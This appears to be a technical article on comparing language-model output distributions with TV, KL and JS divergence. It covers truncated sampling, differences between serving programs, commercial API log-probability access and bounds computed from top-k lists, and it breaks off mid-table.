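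Whether a program returns log-probabilities from before or after temperature is applied can change between versions. A user can test this by requesting the log-probabilities of the first token after the same prompt at two temperatures, with truncation off. If they match apart from small rounding differences, the program returns them from before temperature is applied. The test requires control over the temperature, which some commercial APIs don't offer.

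## How truncated sampling changes the comparison

Temperature scaling leaves every token possible, but truncated sampling sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. This can make the KL divergence infinite when two models differ only slightly, or completely hide a real difference between them.

### Which tokens survive

Suppose a model continues "Tomorrow it will be" with five possible tokens, whose probabilities are in the second column of the table below.

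Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, only "sunny" and "cloudy" remain. Their probabilities add up to 0.80, so the program divides each by 0.80 to make them add up to 1 again.

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the running total goes from 0.50 to 0.80 to 0.95, so "windy" is the last token kept.

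Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, sets the cutoff at a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.05 and a top-token probability of 0.50, the cutoff is 0.025, so min-p removes only "foggy".

| Token | Original | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.526 | 0.510 |
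| cloudy | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.316 | 0.306 |
| windy | 0.15 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.153 |
| rainy | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| foggy | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail mass | | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens however confident the model is, whereas the other two rules keep fewer when it is confident. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example in which top-p keeps too few. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with a threshold of 0.95 removes every other token, including reasonable continuations such as "was". Min-p does the same at the settings Nguyen and colleagues recommend, 0.05 to 0.1, because the cutoff is then at least 0.048 and all the other tokens together have a probability of only 0.04.

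The order of temperature and truncation also matters. vLLM applies temperature first, then min-p, top-k and top-p. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a sentence about rainbows ends with "dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 0.983 at T = 1 but only 0.344 at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 removes about 0.10 of the probability mass, while min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps only "light" and "sunlight" and removes 0.575. If truncation came before temperature, both rules would keep only "light" at any temperature.

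Programs can also combine top-k and top-p in different ways, so two programs with identical settings can keep different tokens. FlashInfer, a library of sampling routines for graphics processors, applies top-k first by default but can apply both at once. In the weather example with k = 3 and a top-p threshold of 0.82, applying top-k first gives "sunny" and "cloudy" a combined probability of 0.842 after rescaling. That meets the threshold, so "windy" is dropped. If both rules use the original probabilities, the two tokens total only 0.80, so "windy" is kept.

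### The distance between a distribution and its truncated copy

Let P be the original distribution, t the tail mass that truncation removes, and P′ the truncated copy. Each surviving token's probability is divided by 1 − t, so the ratio P′/P is 1/(1 − t) for every survivor and zero for the rest. The measures follow from this:

TV(P,P′) = t

KL(P′||P) = −ln(1 − t)

KL(P||P′) = infinity

JS(P,P′) = ln 2 + ½[(1 − t) ln(1 − t) − (2 − t) ln(2 − t)]

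The TV distance is t because the removed tokens lose a total probability of t and the remaining tokens gain it. KL(P′||P) is −ln(1 − t) because it averages only over the remaining tokens, which all have that log ratio. KL(P||P′) is infinite because some tokens with positive probability under P have zero probability under P′.

For JS, the mixture gives each removed token half its original probability, so the ratio of P to the mixture is 2 for those tokens. For a surviving token, the ratio to the mixture is 2(1 − t)/(2 − t) for P and 2/(2 − t) for P′. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios under P and P′, then averaging the two results, gives the formula.

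| Tail mass t | TV | KL(P′‖P) | KL(P‖P′) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | infinite | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.051 | infinite | 0.018 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.223 | infinite | 0.075 |
| 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.856 | infinite | 0.259 |

The top-p column of the weather example has t = 0.05, and min-p in the rainbow example has t = 0.575. Only t matters, not the size of the vocabulary or how the probability is spread within the tail. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) prove the TV and KL results in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*. They study attention, the part of a language model that weighs earlier tokens, but attention uses the same softmax, and the algebra holds for any rule that keeps some tokens and rescales their probabilities.

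For small t, all the finite measures grow in proportion to t, with JS at about 0.35t. The growth is linear because truncation takes away all of a removed token's probability, however little it had. For small shifts among likely tokens, KL and JS grow with the square of the change.

Even when truncation removes only a small tail at each token, the effect grows with the length of the text. If it removes probability mass t at each of n tokens, the TV distance between the full and truncated sequence distributions is 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) considers a tail of 0.001. A 200-token text from the full model then has an 18% chance of containing at least one tail token, so the sequence TV is 0.18. With t = 0.05, it reaches 0.92 after 50 tokens.

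### Comparing truncated models with a reference

Truncation often improves a model's text, but it usually makes KL(reference||model) infinite. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) suggests that an infinite divergence may be too harsh a penalty for a good text generator.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues tested how the choice of measure affects the result. They applied top-k, top-p and other sampling rules to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two early open models. They compared the resulting distributions with the next-token distributions of GPT-J, a larger model with the same vocabulary, and with the actual next tokens in web text. Where zero probabilities would have made a divergence infinite, they added 10⁻⁶ to the probabilities and rescaled them.

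Stronger truncation generally raised the cross-entropy averaged under the reference and lowered the cross-entropy averaged under the truncated model. Truncation therefore brought the model closer to the reference by the second measure. But KL(model||reference) tended to rise, because it also subtracts the truncated model's entropy, which falls as truncation gets stronger.

TV also gave conflicting results. Stronger truncation raised the TV distance from GPT-J but generally lowered the distance from web text, and Meister, Pimentel and colleagues could not clearly explain the difference. A likely reason is that each context in web text usually has only one recorded next token. The reference distribution then gives that token a probability of 1, and TV is 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.

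If the next token follows the original weather distribution, the model gives it a probability of 0.364 on average, and top-p raises this to 0.382. The average TV falls from 0.636 to 0.618, even though the distribution was exactly right before truncation. Using single observed tokens as the reference therefore gives a better score to a model that is too sharp.

With GPT-J as the reference, KL(model||reference) and TV correlated more strongly with text quality than the smoothed KL(reference||model) did. Their rank correlations with MAUVE, an automatic score of how closely generated text resembles human text, ranged from −0.73 to −0.80, compared with −0.33 to −0.49 for the smoothed KL. A negative correlation means that a smaller divergence went with a better score. All the models date from 2021 or earlier, so the exact values may not hold for current ones.

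### When two models keep different tokens

Truncation can also leave two models with different sets of tokens. Suppose one model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.101 and 0.099, and another gives them 0.50, 0.30, 0.099 and 0.101. The models are almost identical, but top-k with k = 3 removes the fourth token from the first model and the third token from the second.

| Measure | Full distributions | After top-k, k = 3 |
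|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.002 | 0.112 |
| JS | 0.00001 | 0.078 |
| KL, either direction | 0.00004 | infinite |

Under top-k, both models keep the same number of tokens. If the sets of kept tokens differ, each contains a token that the other lacks, so KL is infinite in both directions. Top-p and min-p can keep sets of different sizes. If the larger set contains the smaller one, KL is finite when averaged under the model that keeps fewer tokens.

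Near-ties can change which tokens truncation keeps, even for a single model. Price and colleagues recorded the top 20 tokens from five Qwen models up to 64 times per context. The combined lists for each context contained on average 3% to 5% more than 20 distinct tokens for four of the models, and about 10% more for the fifth. Small numerical differences between runs moved some tokens across the cutoff, although the weights were unchanged.

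One remedy is to truncate both models to the same set of tokens. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes this for training setups in which one program generates text with top-p and another scores it without truncation. The scoring program can reuse the set of tokens kept during generation. In the example above, keeping the first three tokens for both models brings TV back to about 0.002. This value covers only the shared set, so it leaves out any difference in what each model can produce.

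The other remedy is to turn off truncation during generation, as *Stale but Stable* does in its experiments. The KL between its two programs was then on the order of 0.001.

### One model served by two programs

Price and colleagues measured the effect of truncation on whole texts in a case study. They ran the small open model Qwen3-0.6B, with the same weights, on vLLM and on SGLang, another program for serving language models. Each program generated 512 texts of 500 tokens from the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint", at temperature 1 with top-k set to 20.

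To score a text, they had each program generate it again. At every step they recorded the program's probabilities, then replaced the token it had drawn with the text's actual next token. This replay follows the same computation as ordinary generation. Repeated replays gave nearly identical probabilities, and neither program assigned zero probability to a token it had generated itself.

The TV distance was 0.586. An observer who knows both distributions could therefore identify which program wrote a story with 79% accuracy, even though both programs use the same weights.

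Support mismatch contributed 0.29, about half of the distance. A text counts fully towards TV if it contains even one token outside the other program's top 20, and 29% of the texts contained one. If such tokens were evenly spread, about one in every 1,500 tokens would produce this share.

The rest came from tokens that both programs kept but gave slightly different probabilities. Their log-probabilities typically differed by about 0.05. If these differences were independent, they would typically add up to about 1.1 over 500 tokens, enough to make a text about three times as likely under one program as under the other.

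Price and colleagues then generated and scored new texts with other values of k. The last column below shows the shared-token part divided by the fraction of texts without a mismatch.

| Top-k | TV | Part from mismatch | Part from shared tokens | Average over texts without mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

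Texts without a mismatch contributed about the same on average at k = 20 and k = 100, so the fall in TV between those settings comes almost entirely from mismatch. TV did not level off as k rose, so Price and colleagues did not estimate its value without truncation.

The prompt mattered about as much as k. Across six prompts, TV ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for the story. The model was more confident when writing code, giving the tokens it generated an average probability of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the story. The two programs differed less on tokens the model was confident about. Those tokens are also further from the cutoff, so they are less likely to cause a mismatch. Price and colleagues consider this explanation suggestive because they checked it only on these two prompts.

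Batch size, the number of texts a program processes together, also affects the probabilities. When Price and colleagues rescored the same texts in batches of 256 and 1,024, they got 0.363 and 0.423. They compared these values with the original 0.586, but the rescoring used the top 100 tokens instead of the top 20, so the difference of 0.06 between the two batch sizes is a fairer indication of the effect. Both values use texts from the original batches of 512, so neither is the TV between the programs at the new batch size.

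The scoring method can also introduce errors. SGLang and vLLM each have an interface that scores a whole text in one call, but it gave zero probability to 37% of SGLang's own texts and 0.6% of vLLM's. The estimated TV changed only from 0.586 to 0.550, partly because the interface also made the differences between shared tokens look smaller. Repeating the calls doesn't reduce the error, since the interface returns almost the same wrong score each time. Scoring each program's own texts can reveal the problem, because those texts should almost never receive zero probability.

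In a separate run with longer texts, TV was 0.541 at 500 tokens and 0.677 at 2,000. These values are less reliable because SGLang did not have enough memory to process all 512 long texts at once, so its batches differed between generation and scoring. During scoring, it assigned zero probability to at least one of its own tokens in 19% of texts at 500 tokens and 52% at 2,000. Part of the measured mismatch therefore came from scoring rather than from a difference between the programs.

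These numbers come from one small model and one pair of programs, and other models may give quite different values. The sensitivity to k is more likely to hold across models, because any model has tokens with nearly equal probabilities at the cutoff.

### Full or served distributions

A researcher can compare the models' full distributions or their served distributions, which are the ones sampled from after temperature and truncation are applied. The served distributions can differ more or less than the full ones. In the example with four tokens, truncation raised TV from 0.002 to 0.112. Truncation can also remove a difference. Suppose two models give the same probabilities to "sunny", "cloudy" and "windy", but one gives the remaining 0.05 to "rainy" and the other gives it to "foggy". Their full distributions have a TV of 0.05, but after top-p with a threshold of 0.9 they are identical.

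The full distributions are better for finding out what fine-tuning or quantization did to a model. They show changes in rare tokens, and KL stays finite. They also don't depend on sampling settings, which a developer may change later.

The served distributions are the better choice for someone deciding whether to switch providers of an open model. If one provider uses top-k 20 and the other uses top-k 100, users receive different distributions even if the weights are the same. But that difference doesn't show that either provider has replaced the model. Testing for a replacement requires the same settings on both sides, or the full distributions. Price and colleagues recommend reporting the text length, truncation, and serving configuration with any distance between served models.

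Mixing truncated and untruncated distributions answers neither question. For example, vLLM returns unprocessed log-probabilities by default, so texts sampled with truncation come from the truncated distribution P′, but their log-probabilities come from the untruncated distribution P.

Suppose P is the weather distribution and the program samples from it with top-p at 0.9. The other model, Q, gives "rainy" and "foggy" a combined probability of 0.001 and otherwise keeps P's proportions. The true KL(P||Q) is 0.148 nats. But the samples never include "rainy" or "foggy", and ln(P/Q) is −0.050 for every other token, so the estimate is −0.050 however many samples the researcher draws.

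To estimate KL between the full distributions, researchers should sample at T = 1 with truncation off. To compare the served distributions in vLLM, they need the "processed_logprobs" setting. KL between these distributions may be infinite, so TV or JS is usually more informative.

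## Which probabilities commercial APIs return

Researchers who run a model themselves can read its whole next-token distribution, before or after truncation. Customers of a commercial API get at most a short list of the most likely tokens with their log-probabilities. By late 2026, several leading closed models returned no probabilities.

### Provider by provider

Whether OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the options for log-probabilities, temperature and top-p unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can be set to "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't, so log-probabilities are unavailable for those two. Log-probabilities from the other three describe the model's behaviour with reasoning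 switched off, whereas GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, reasons at medium effort by default.

OpenAI's API lists at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to the reference page *Create chat completion*. If the model produces a token outside those 20, the API reports its log-probability as −9999, a code for "very unlikely". If a program treats −9999 as a real log-probability for one token in 1,000, the average negative log-probability rises by about 10 nats per token.

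The API doesn't always behave as the documentation suggests. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested earlier models with effort set to "none". GPT-5.1 returned lists of up to five tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave server errors for any list longer than one token. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned 20 tokens, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

Google has withdrawn log-probabilities from newer models. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none when Gemini 2.5 Flash did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A reply in August 2026 said that this was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". Users in an earlier thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, had been getting log-probabilities from preview versions of Gemini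 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until requests began to fail one day.

Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page listed the log-probability options as having no effect. An essay republished by O'Reilly says Anthropic has never provided log-probabilities. The compatibility layer returns only one answer per request, so collecting 1,000 samples takes 1,000 requests.

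xAI's older models return up to eight tokens. xAI's *Chat Completions* stated in October 2026 that grok-4.20 and newer models don't support the option. Like Anthropic's layer, xAI's API gives no error when a request includes it, so a program has to check that a list actually arrived.

DeepSeek, by contrast, has expanded access to log-probabilities. Its older documentation, reproduced in Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, listed them as unsupported for its reasoning model. By November 2026, DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* described log-probability lists of up to 20 tokens, with separate lists for the answer and the reasoning. While the model reasons, temperature has no effect, and deepseek-v4-pro sets top-p to 0.95 if tool calling is enabled and 1.0 if it isn't. Enabling tool calling can therefore change the truncation even when the prompt is otherwise the same.

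Other companies host open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested every endpoint (one model served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, including some that serve Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models.

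| Provider | Longest list | Availability | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | GPT-6 models only with reasoning effort "none"; unavailable for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Late 2026 |
| Google | None for Gemini 3.X | Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | None | The compatibility layer ignores the option | October 2026 |
| xAI | 8 | Only models older than grok-4.20 | October 2026 |
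| DeepSeek | 20 | Answer and reasoning tokens | November 2026 |
| Fireworks, Azure | 5 | Some endpoints | 2025 |
| Other hosts on OpenRouter | 20 | Some endpoints | 2025 |

The chat APIs of OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek return log-probabilities for tokens the model generates, but can't score text the user supplies. This rules out the simplest estimate of KL divergence from samples, which needs the second model's probability for each text the first model wrote.

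### How access narrowed, and why

OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat interface on 15 December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). The interface listed the five most likely tokens at first and later the top 20. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) reported that such partial access could be enough to recover the probabilities of tokens outside the list.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (March 2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary API access to recover the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation, for less than $20. In another 2024 paper, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta also found that API outputs leaked proprietary information.

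Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing and report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Security was therefore the reason for the 2024 restrictions, but it doesn't fully explain the later ones, because OpenAI kept offering probability lists for new models such as GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

The providers have said little about the reasons for the later restrictions. For some GPT-5 models, OpenAI's error message read "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", with no reason given. There is no explanation in the reply on Google's forum or on the xAI and Anthropic pages either.

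The essay that O'Reilly republished suggests that providers want to make distillation harder. A competitor can train a student model on a stronger model's answers alone, but the student learns more from each example if it comes with probabilities. DeepSeek's policy fits this explanation. The company publishes the weights of many of its models, and anyone who has the weights can compute the full distributions, so hiding a list of 20 tokens would protect very little. The explanation is still an inference about the other companies' motives.

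### What a list means for a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning before its visible answer. Many providers hide this chain or show only a summary. The probabilities of the answer's tokens depend on the chain as well as the prompt, so the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is an average over all possible chains r:

P(y|x) = Σᵣ P(r|x) P(y|x,r)

The list of probabilities returned with an answer gives only P(y|x,r), the probability of answer y given prompt x and the one reasoning chain r that the model generated. This can be very different from the average over all the chains the model could have generated.

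Suppose two reasoning models answer a yes-or-no question. In both, the probability of "yes" is 0.99 after a chain that favours "yes" and 0.02 after a chain that favours "no". The first model writes a chain favouring "yes" 70% of the time, and the second does so 40% of the time. Their overall probabilities of answering "yes" are therefore 0.70 and 0.41, but every list returned for either model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 or 0.02.

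A researcher who requests one list from each model and compares the two will usually get a misleading result. Every divergence is zero if both chains favour the same answer, and TV is 0.97 if they favour different ones. The table compares the true divergences between the answer distributions with the average divergences computed from single lists.

| Comparison | TV | KL (nats) | JS (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
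| First and second model, true value | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| First and second model, one list each | 0.52 | 2.13 | 0.33 |
| First model and itself, true value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First model and itself, one list each | 0.41 | 1.73 | 0.26 |

Single lists make the models look too far apart on average, for all three measures and any pair of models. Averaging the divergences from many pairs of lists doesn't help, because that average is the inflated value in the table. The researcher has to average each model's probabilities over many chains before computing the divergence.

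For short answers, the researcher could also ignore the lists and count how often each answer appears. In the example, averaging the first model's lists gives an estimate with only 6% less variance than counting its answers, because each chain of reasoning nearly determines the answer. Researchers therefore lose little when a provider withholds the lists for a model like this, since they can sample repeatedly instead. The lists reduce variance more when the answer is still uncertain after the reasoning.

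Open weights don't make the answer distribution computable either. They make it possible to compute the exact next-token distribution after a given chain, but there are far too many possible chains to sum over. One alternative is to treat the chain and the answer as a single text and apply the chain rule for KL, but the result also counts differences in the reasoning. Two models that always give the same answers but word their reasoning differently could have a large KL.

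Another option is to hold the chain fixed and compare the answers that follow it. This requires access to the chain. DeepSeek's API returns the full reasoning text, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, and a beta feature lets users supply reasoning for the model to continue from. This comparison shows how the models turn that reasoning into an answer, but not how likely each model is to produce the reasoning.

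### Noise and precision

Even a non-reasoning model can return different log-probabilities for identical requests. In August 2025, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. The likely causes are the other requests processed in the same batch and differences between the machines that handle successive requests. Random sampling can't be the cause, because the model computes these probabilities before it draws a token.

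This noise makes a model appear to differ from itself. Suppose each log-probability has an independent random error of about 0.05, close to the typical difference that Price and colleagues found between two programs running the same weights. If the probability is spread over many tokens, two readings of the same distribution have a TV of about 0.03 and a KL of about 0.0025 nats. Averaging ten readings on each side lowers the TV to about 0.01 and the KL to about 0.00025 nats. Comparing an API with itself first shows how large a divergence must be to stand out from the noise.

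Chauvin and colleagues' test for API changes works on this principle. They average the log-probabilities from two sets of requests and check whether the averages differ more than they would if the same responses were split at random. In experiments on five small open models, they detected some changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

The returned values also reflect the number format the model uses internally. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues reliably identified this format from one API response. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a 16-bit format.

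Between 16 and 32, BF16 can only represent multiples of 0.125, so a logit of 20.05 becomes 20. Rounding can move a logit in this range by up to 0.0625, enough to change a token's probability relative to the others by about 6%. If two models round their logits this way and spread their probability over many tokens, rounding alone adds about 0.001 nats to the KL between them.

Whether rounding the logits counts as an error depends on the research question. If the server also samples from the rounded logits, they correctly describe the served distribution. But rounding may hide the effect of a small amount of fine-tuning, and averaging over repeated requests won't necessarily remove the rounding error.

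### Why open-weight models dominate the research

Full distributions are easy to get from an open-weight model. For example, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calculated the probability that a model would reproduce given passages from books, and a single run over each passage produced the logits for all its tokens.

Most detailed measurements of divergence therefore come from open models, often small ones such as GPT-2, Pythia 70M and Qwen3-0.6B. Outside researchers can't easily check whether the values hold for the largest closed models, because they often have only sampled text to compare.

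OpenAI also plans to shut down two older closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. Both return log-probabilities without any reasoning setting. After the shutdown, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat measurements made on them through its API.

Open weights guarantee a stable model only to those who run it themselves. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. OpenAI, xAI and Azure accounted for about a quarter of the total monitoring time but only three of the changes, so the greater monitoring of open-weight endpoints doesn't fully explain the difference.

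Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed a specific change. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. A study that uses a hosted model should therefore record the provider and the dates of its requests, and repeat some early requests at the end to check for changes.

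## What can be computed from partial probabilities

A top-k list leaves out most of the vocabulary, but it still gives the total probability of the missing tokens, because all the probabilities add up to 1. Two such lists are enough to compute upper and lower bounds on TV and JS and a lower bound on KL. Comparisons of whole texts depend on which model's probabilities a researcher can get for which texts.

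### Lower bounds from pooling

Suppose two APIs each return the three likeliest continuations of "Tomorrow it will be", and both lists contain the same tokens:

| Token | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| cloudy | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| windy | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| all others | 0.05 | 0.12 |

If we treat "all others" as a single token, we have two complete distributions with four entries each. Their TV is 0.12, their JS is 0.011 nats, their KL(p||q) is 0.042 nats, and their KL(q||p) is 0.051 nats. The true values for the full distributions can't be lower than these.

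Replacing every unlisted token with the word "other" cannot increase any of the three measures. This follows from the data processing inequality, which applies when both models' outputs go through the same procedure, regardless of which model produced them. An observer who sees the original token could always make the replacement themselves, so seeing only "other" can't improve their guess about the source.

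For KL, a formula gives the exact amount that pooling loses:

KL(p||q) = KL(pooled) + t · KL(p_tail||q_tail)

Here t is p's tail mass, and p_tail and q_tail are the two tails, each rescaled to add up to 1. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if both models divide their tails among the unlisted tokens in the same proportions.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, use the pooled KL when training language models. They call it an extremely tight bound because the list typically holds more than 99% of the probability. Whether it is tight enough depends on the size of the divergence being measured. If t is 0.01 and the KL between the tails is 1 nat, pooling misses 0.01 nats. That hardly matters when the total is 0.5 nats, but it would far exceed a KL of 0.001 nats between two programs serving the same model.

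### Upper bounds from the tail masses

Each token adds ½|p(x) − q(x)| to TV, an amount that is at most ½(p(x) + q(x)), so the unlisted tokens together add at most ½(t + u), where u is q's tail mass. In JS, each model's probability for a token is at most twice the mixture's, so the unlisted tokens together add at most ½(t + u) ln 2.

| Measure | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.12 | 0.17 |
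| JS | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.042 | no limit |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.051 | no limit |

TV and JS approach their upper bounds if the two tails have almost no tokens in common. KL has no upper bound because almost all of p's tail probability could be on one token to which q gives an arbitrarily small probability. For example, p might give "rainy" a probability of 0.05. With the same two lists, KL(p||q) is then 0.63 nats if q gives "rainy" a probability of 10⁻⁶, and 0.97 nats if q gives it 10⁻⁹.

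The range for TV is exactly as wide as the smaller of the two tail masses, here 0.05, so it is narrow whenever either model is confident. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka et al., 2025) reports tail masses at 180,000 tokens written by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model. With ten tokens listed, the median tail mass was below 0.0001, so the range for TV at a typical position is narrower than 0.0001. An average over many positions can be less precise, because positions where the model is uncertain have much larger tails.

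### When the lists contain different tokens

Now suppose q's third token is "rainy" instead of "windy", still with probability 0.08. The lists no longer include q's probability for "windy" or p's for "rainy", but they limit both. q's probability for "windy" can't be more than 0.08, or "windy" would have replaced "rainy" on the list. For the same reason, p's probability for "rainy" can't be more than 0.10, and p's tail mass lowers that limit to 0.05.

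The simplest approach is to pool every token that isn't on both lists. TV is then at least 0.10 and KL(p||q) at least 0.021. Using the limits raises these bounds to 0.12 and 0.042, because the probability of "windy" must be at least 0.02 lower under q than under p.

The upper bounds get worse because the two shared tokens guarantee an overlap of only 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. TV can therefore be as high as 0.25, and JS can reach 0.125. Replacing the missing probabilities with zero gives the same upper bounds but makes KL infinite, even though q may well assign "windy" a probability of 0.07. Longer lists help because fewer tokens appear on only one of them.

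### Why rescaling the lists fails

A common shortcut is to divide each list by its total, so that it sums to 1, and then compute the divergence as if nothing were missing. In the first example, this turns p into 0.632, 0.263 and 0.105, and q into 0.568, 0.341 and 0.091. The TV is then 0.078 and the KL is 0.014 nats. Both are below the minimum possible values of 0.12 and 0.042, because rescaling discards the difference between the tail masses of 0.05 and 0.12.

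Rescaling can also overestimate the divergence. Suppose p gives two listed tokens 0.50 and 0.30, q gives them 0.30 and 0.50, and both models distribute the remaining 0.20 identically. The true TV is 0.20 and the true KL is 0.102, but rescaling gives 0.25 and 0.128. A rescaled value is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true one.

Leaving out the unlisted tokens without rescaling is no safer. In the first example, the three listed terms of KL(q||p) sum to −0.054, but the true value is at least 0.051.

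In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) train a student on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. They rescale the teacher's probabilities for these tokens to add up to 1 but leave the student's probabilities unchanged. This suits their purpose because they don't want the student to imitate the teacher's tail. Used as a measurement, this method gives the KL between a truncated, rescaled copy of p and the full q, which is 0.142 nats in the first example. Comparing p with itself this way gives 0.051 nats instead of zero.

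Rescaling is correct when the program can only generate the listed tokens. Price and colleagues served their models with top-k set to 20, recorded the top 20 probabilities and rescaled them, which gave them the complete distribution that the models sampled from.

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) tested rescaled lists for training "lenses", small add-ons that turn a model's internal state at some layer into a next-token distribution. Each lens is trained to match the model's final output. On GPT-2 Small, the last layer's lens ended up 0.043 nats from the final output when trained with the full KL, and 0.054 nats away when trained with a rescaled list of 256 tokens. Using the rescaled list cut peak memory use from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes.

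This difference is small, since three runs of a similar lens with different random seeds ranged from 0.039 to 0.049. The difference was much larger over the first four layers, where the average KL was 1.02 with the full objective and 1.63 with a rescaled list of 512 tokens. The rescaled objective ignores any probability that a lens assigns outside the list, and lenses on early layers probably assign a lot there. These figures compare lenses trained in different ways, so they don't measure the error in a top-256 estimate of a particular KL.

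### Guessing or sampling the tail

One way to fill in the tail is to assume that each model spreads its tail mass evenly over the unlisted tokens. Every unlisted token then has the same ratio t/u, so KL, TV and JS are exactly equal to their pooled values.

Zhou and colleagues found a case where the two assumptions give different results. They wanted to predict whether a training step would raise or lower KL(p||q), where p generated the text and q is the model in training. Their formula for the rate of change contains the sum of q(x)(p(x) − q(x)) over all tokens. Pooling adds u(t − u) to this sum for the tail, or −0.0084 in the example. The uniform assumption divides that term by the number of unlisted tokens, often about 100,000, which makes it negligible. Zhou and colleagues regard the uniform version as more faithful, but expect both to behave almost identically when the list holds most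 of the probability.

For entropy, a uniform tail gives a true upper bound, which Moslonka and colleagues use to check how much entropy their lists could be missing. In the example, p's entropy ranges from 1.03 nats, if one token holds all the tail probability, to 1.61 nats, if 100,000 tokens share it equally.

If a researcher can look up any token's probability in both models, sampling can replace the guess. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compute the listed terms exactly, draw one token z from p's tail, and add

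t · ln( p(z) / q(z) )

Suppose p's tail consists of "rainy" at 0.03 and "foggy" at 0.02, and q gives them 0.05 and 0.07. The sampled term is −0.026 if the draw is "rainy", which happens 60% of the time, and −0.063 if it is "foggy". The average is −0.040, exactly what the tail adds to KL(p||q). The estimate is unbiased for a list of any length.

Pettyjohn and colleagues prove that the same holds when several tail tokens are drawn from any distribution that covers the tail, as long as each term is weighted by p(z) divided by the probability of drawing z. With 256 listed and 256 sampled tokens, their lenses reached an average KL of 1.06 in the first four layers, close to the 1.02 reached with the full objective. The last layer did worse, at 0.067.

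The tail may not be worth sampling when lists are long. When Zhang and Ba dropped the tail term with 32 listed tokens, the trained model's average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets was 42.2%, compared with 42.3% when the term was included. This doesn't show that the KL values themselves were accurate. Sampling the tail is also of little use with a commercial API, which doesn't return q(z) if z is missing from its list.

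### What each kind of access allows

Suppose model A is open, so a researcher can compute the probability it assigns to any text, and model B is closed. The table shows what the researcher can compute with different kinds of access to B.

| Access to B | Next-token distributions | KL(B‖A), whole texts | TV, whole texts | KL(A‖B) and JS, whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
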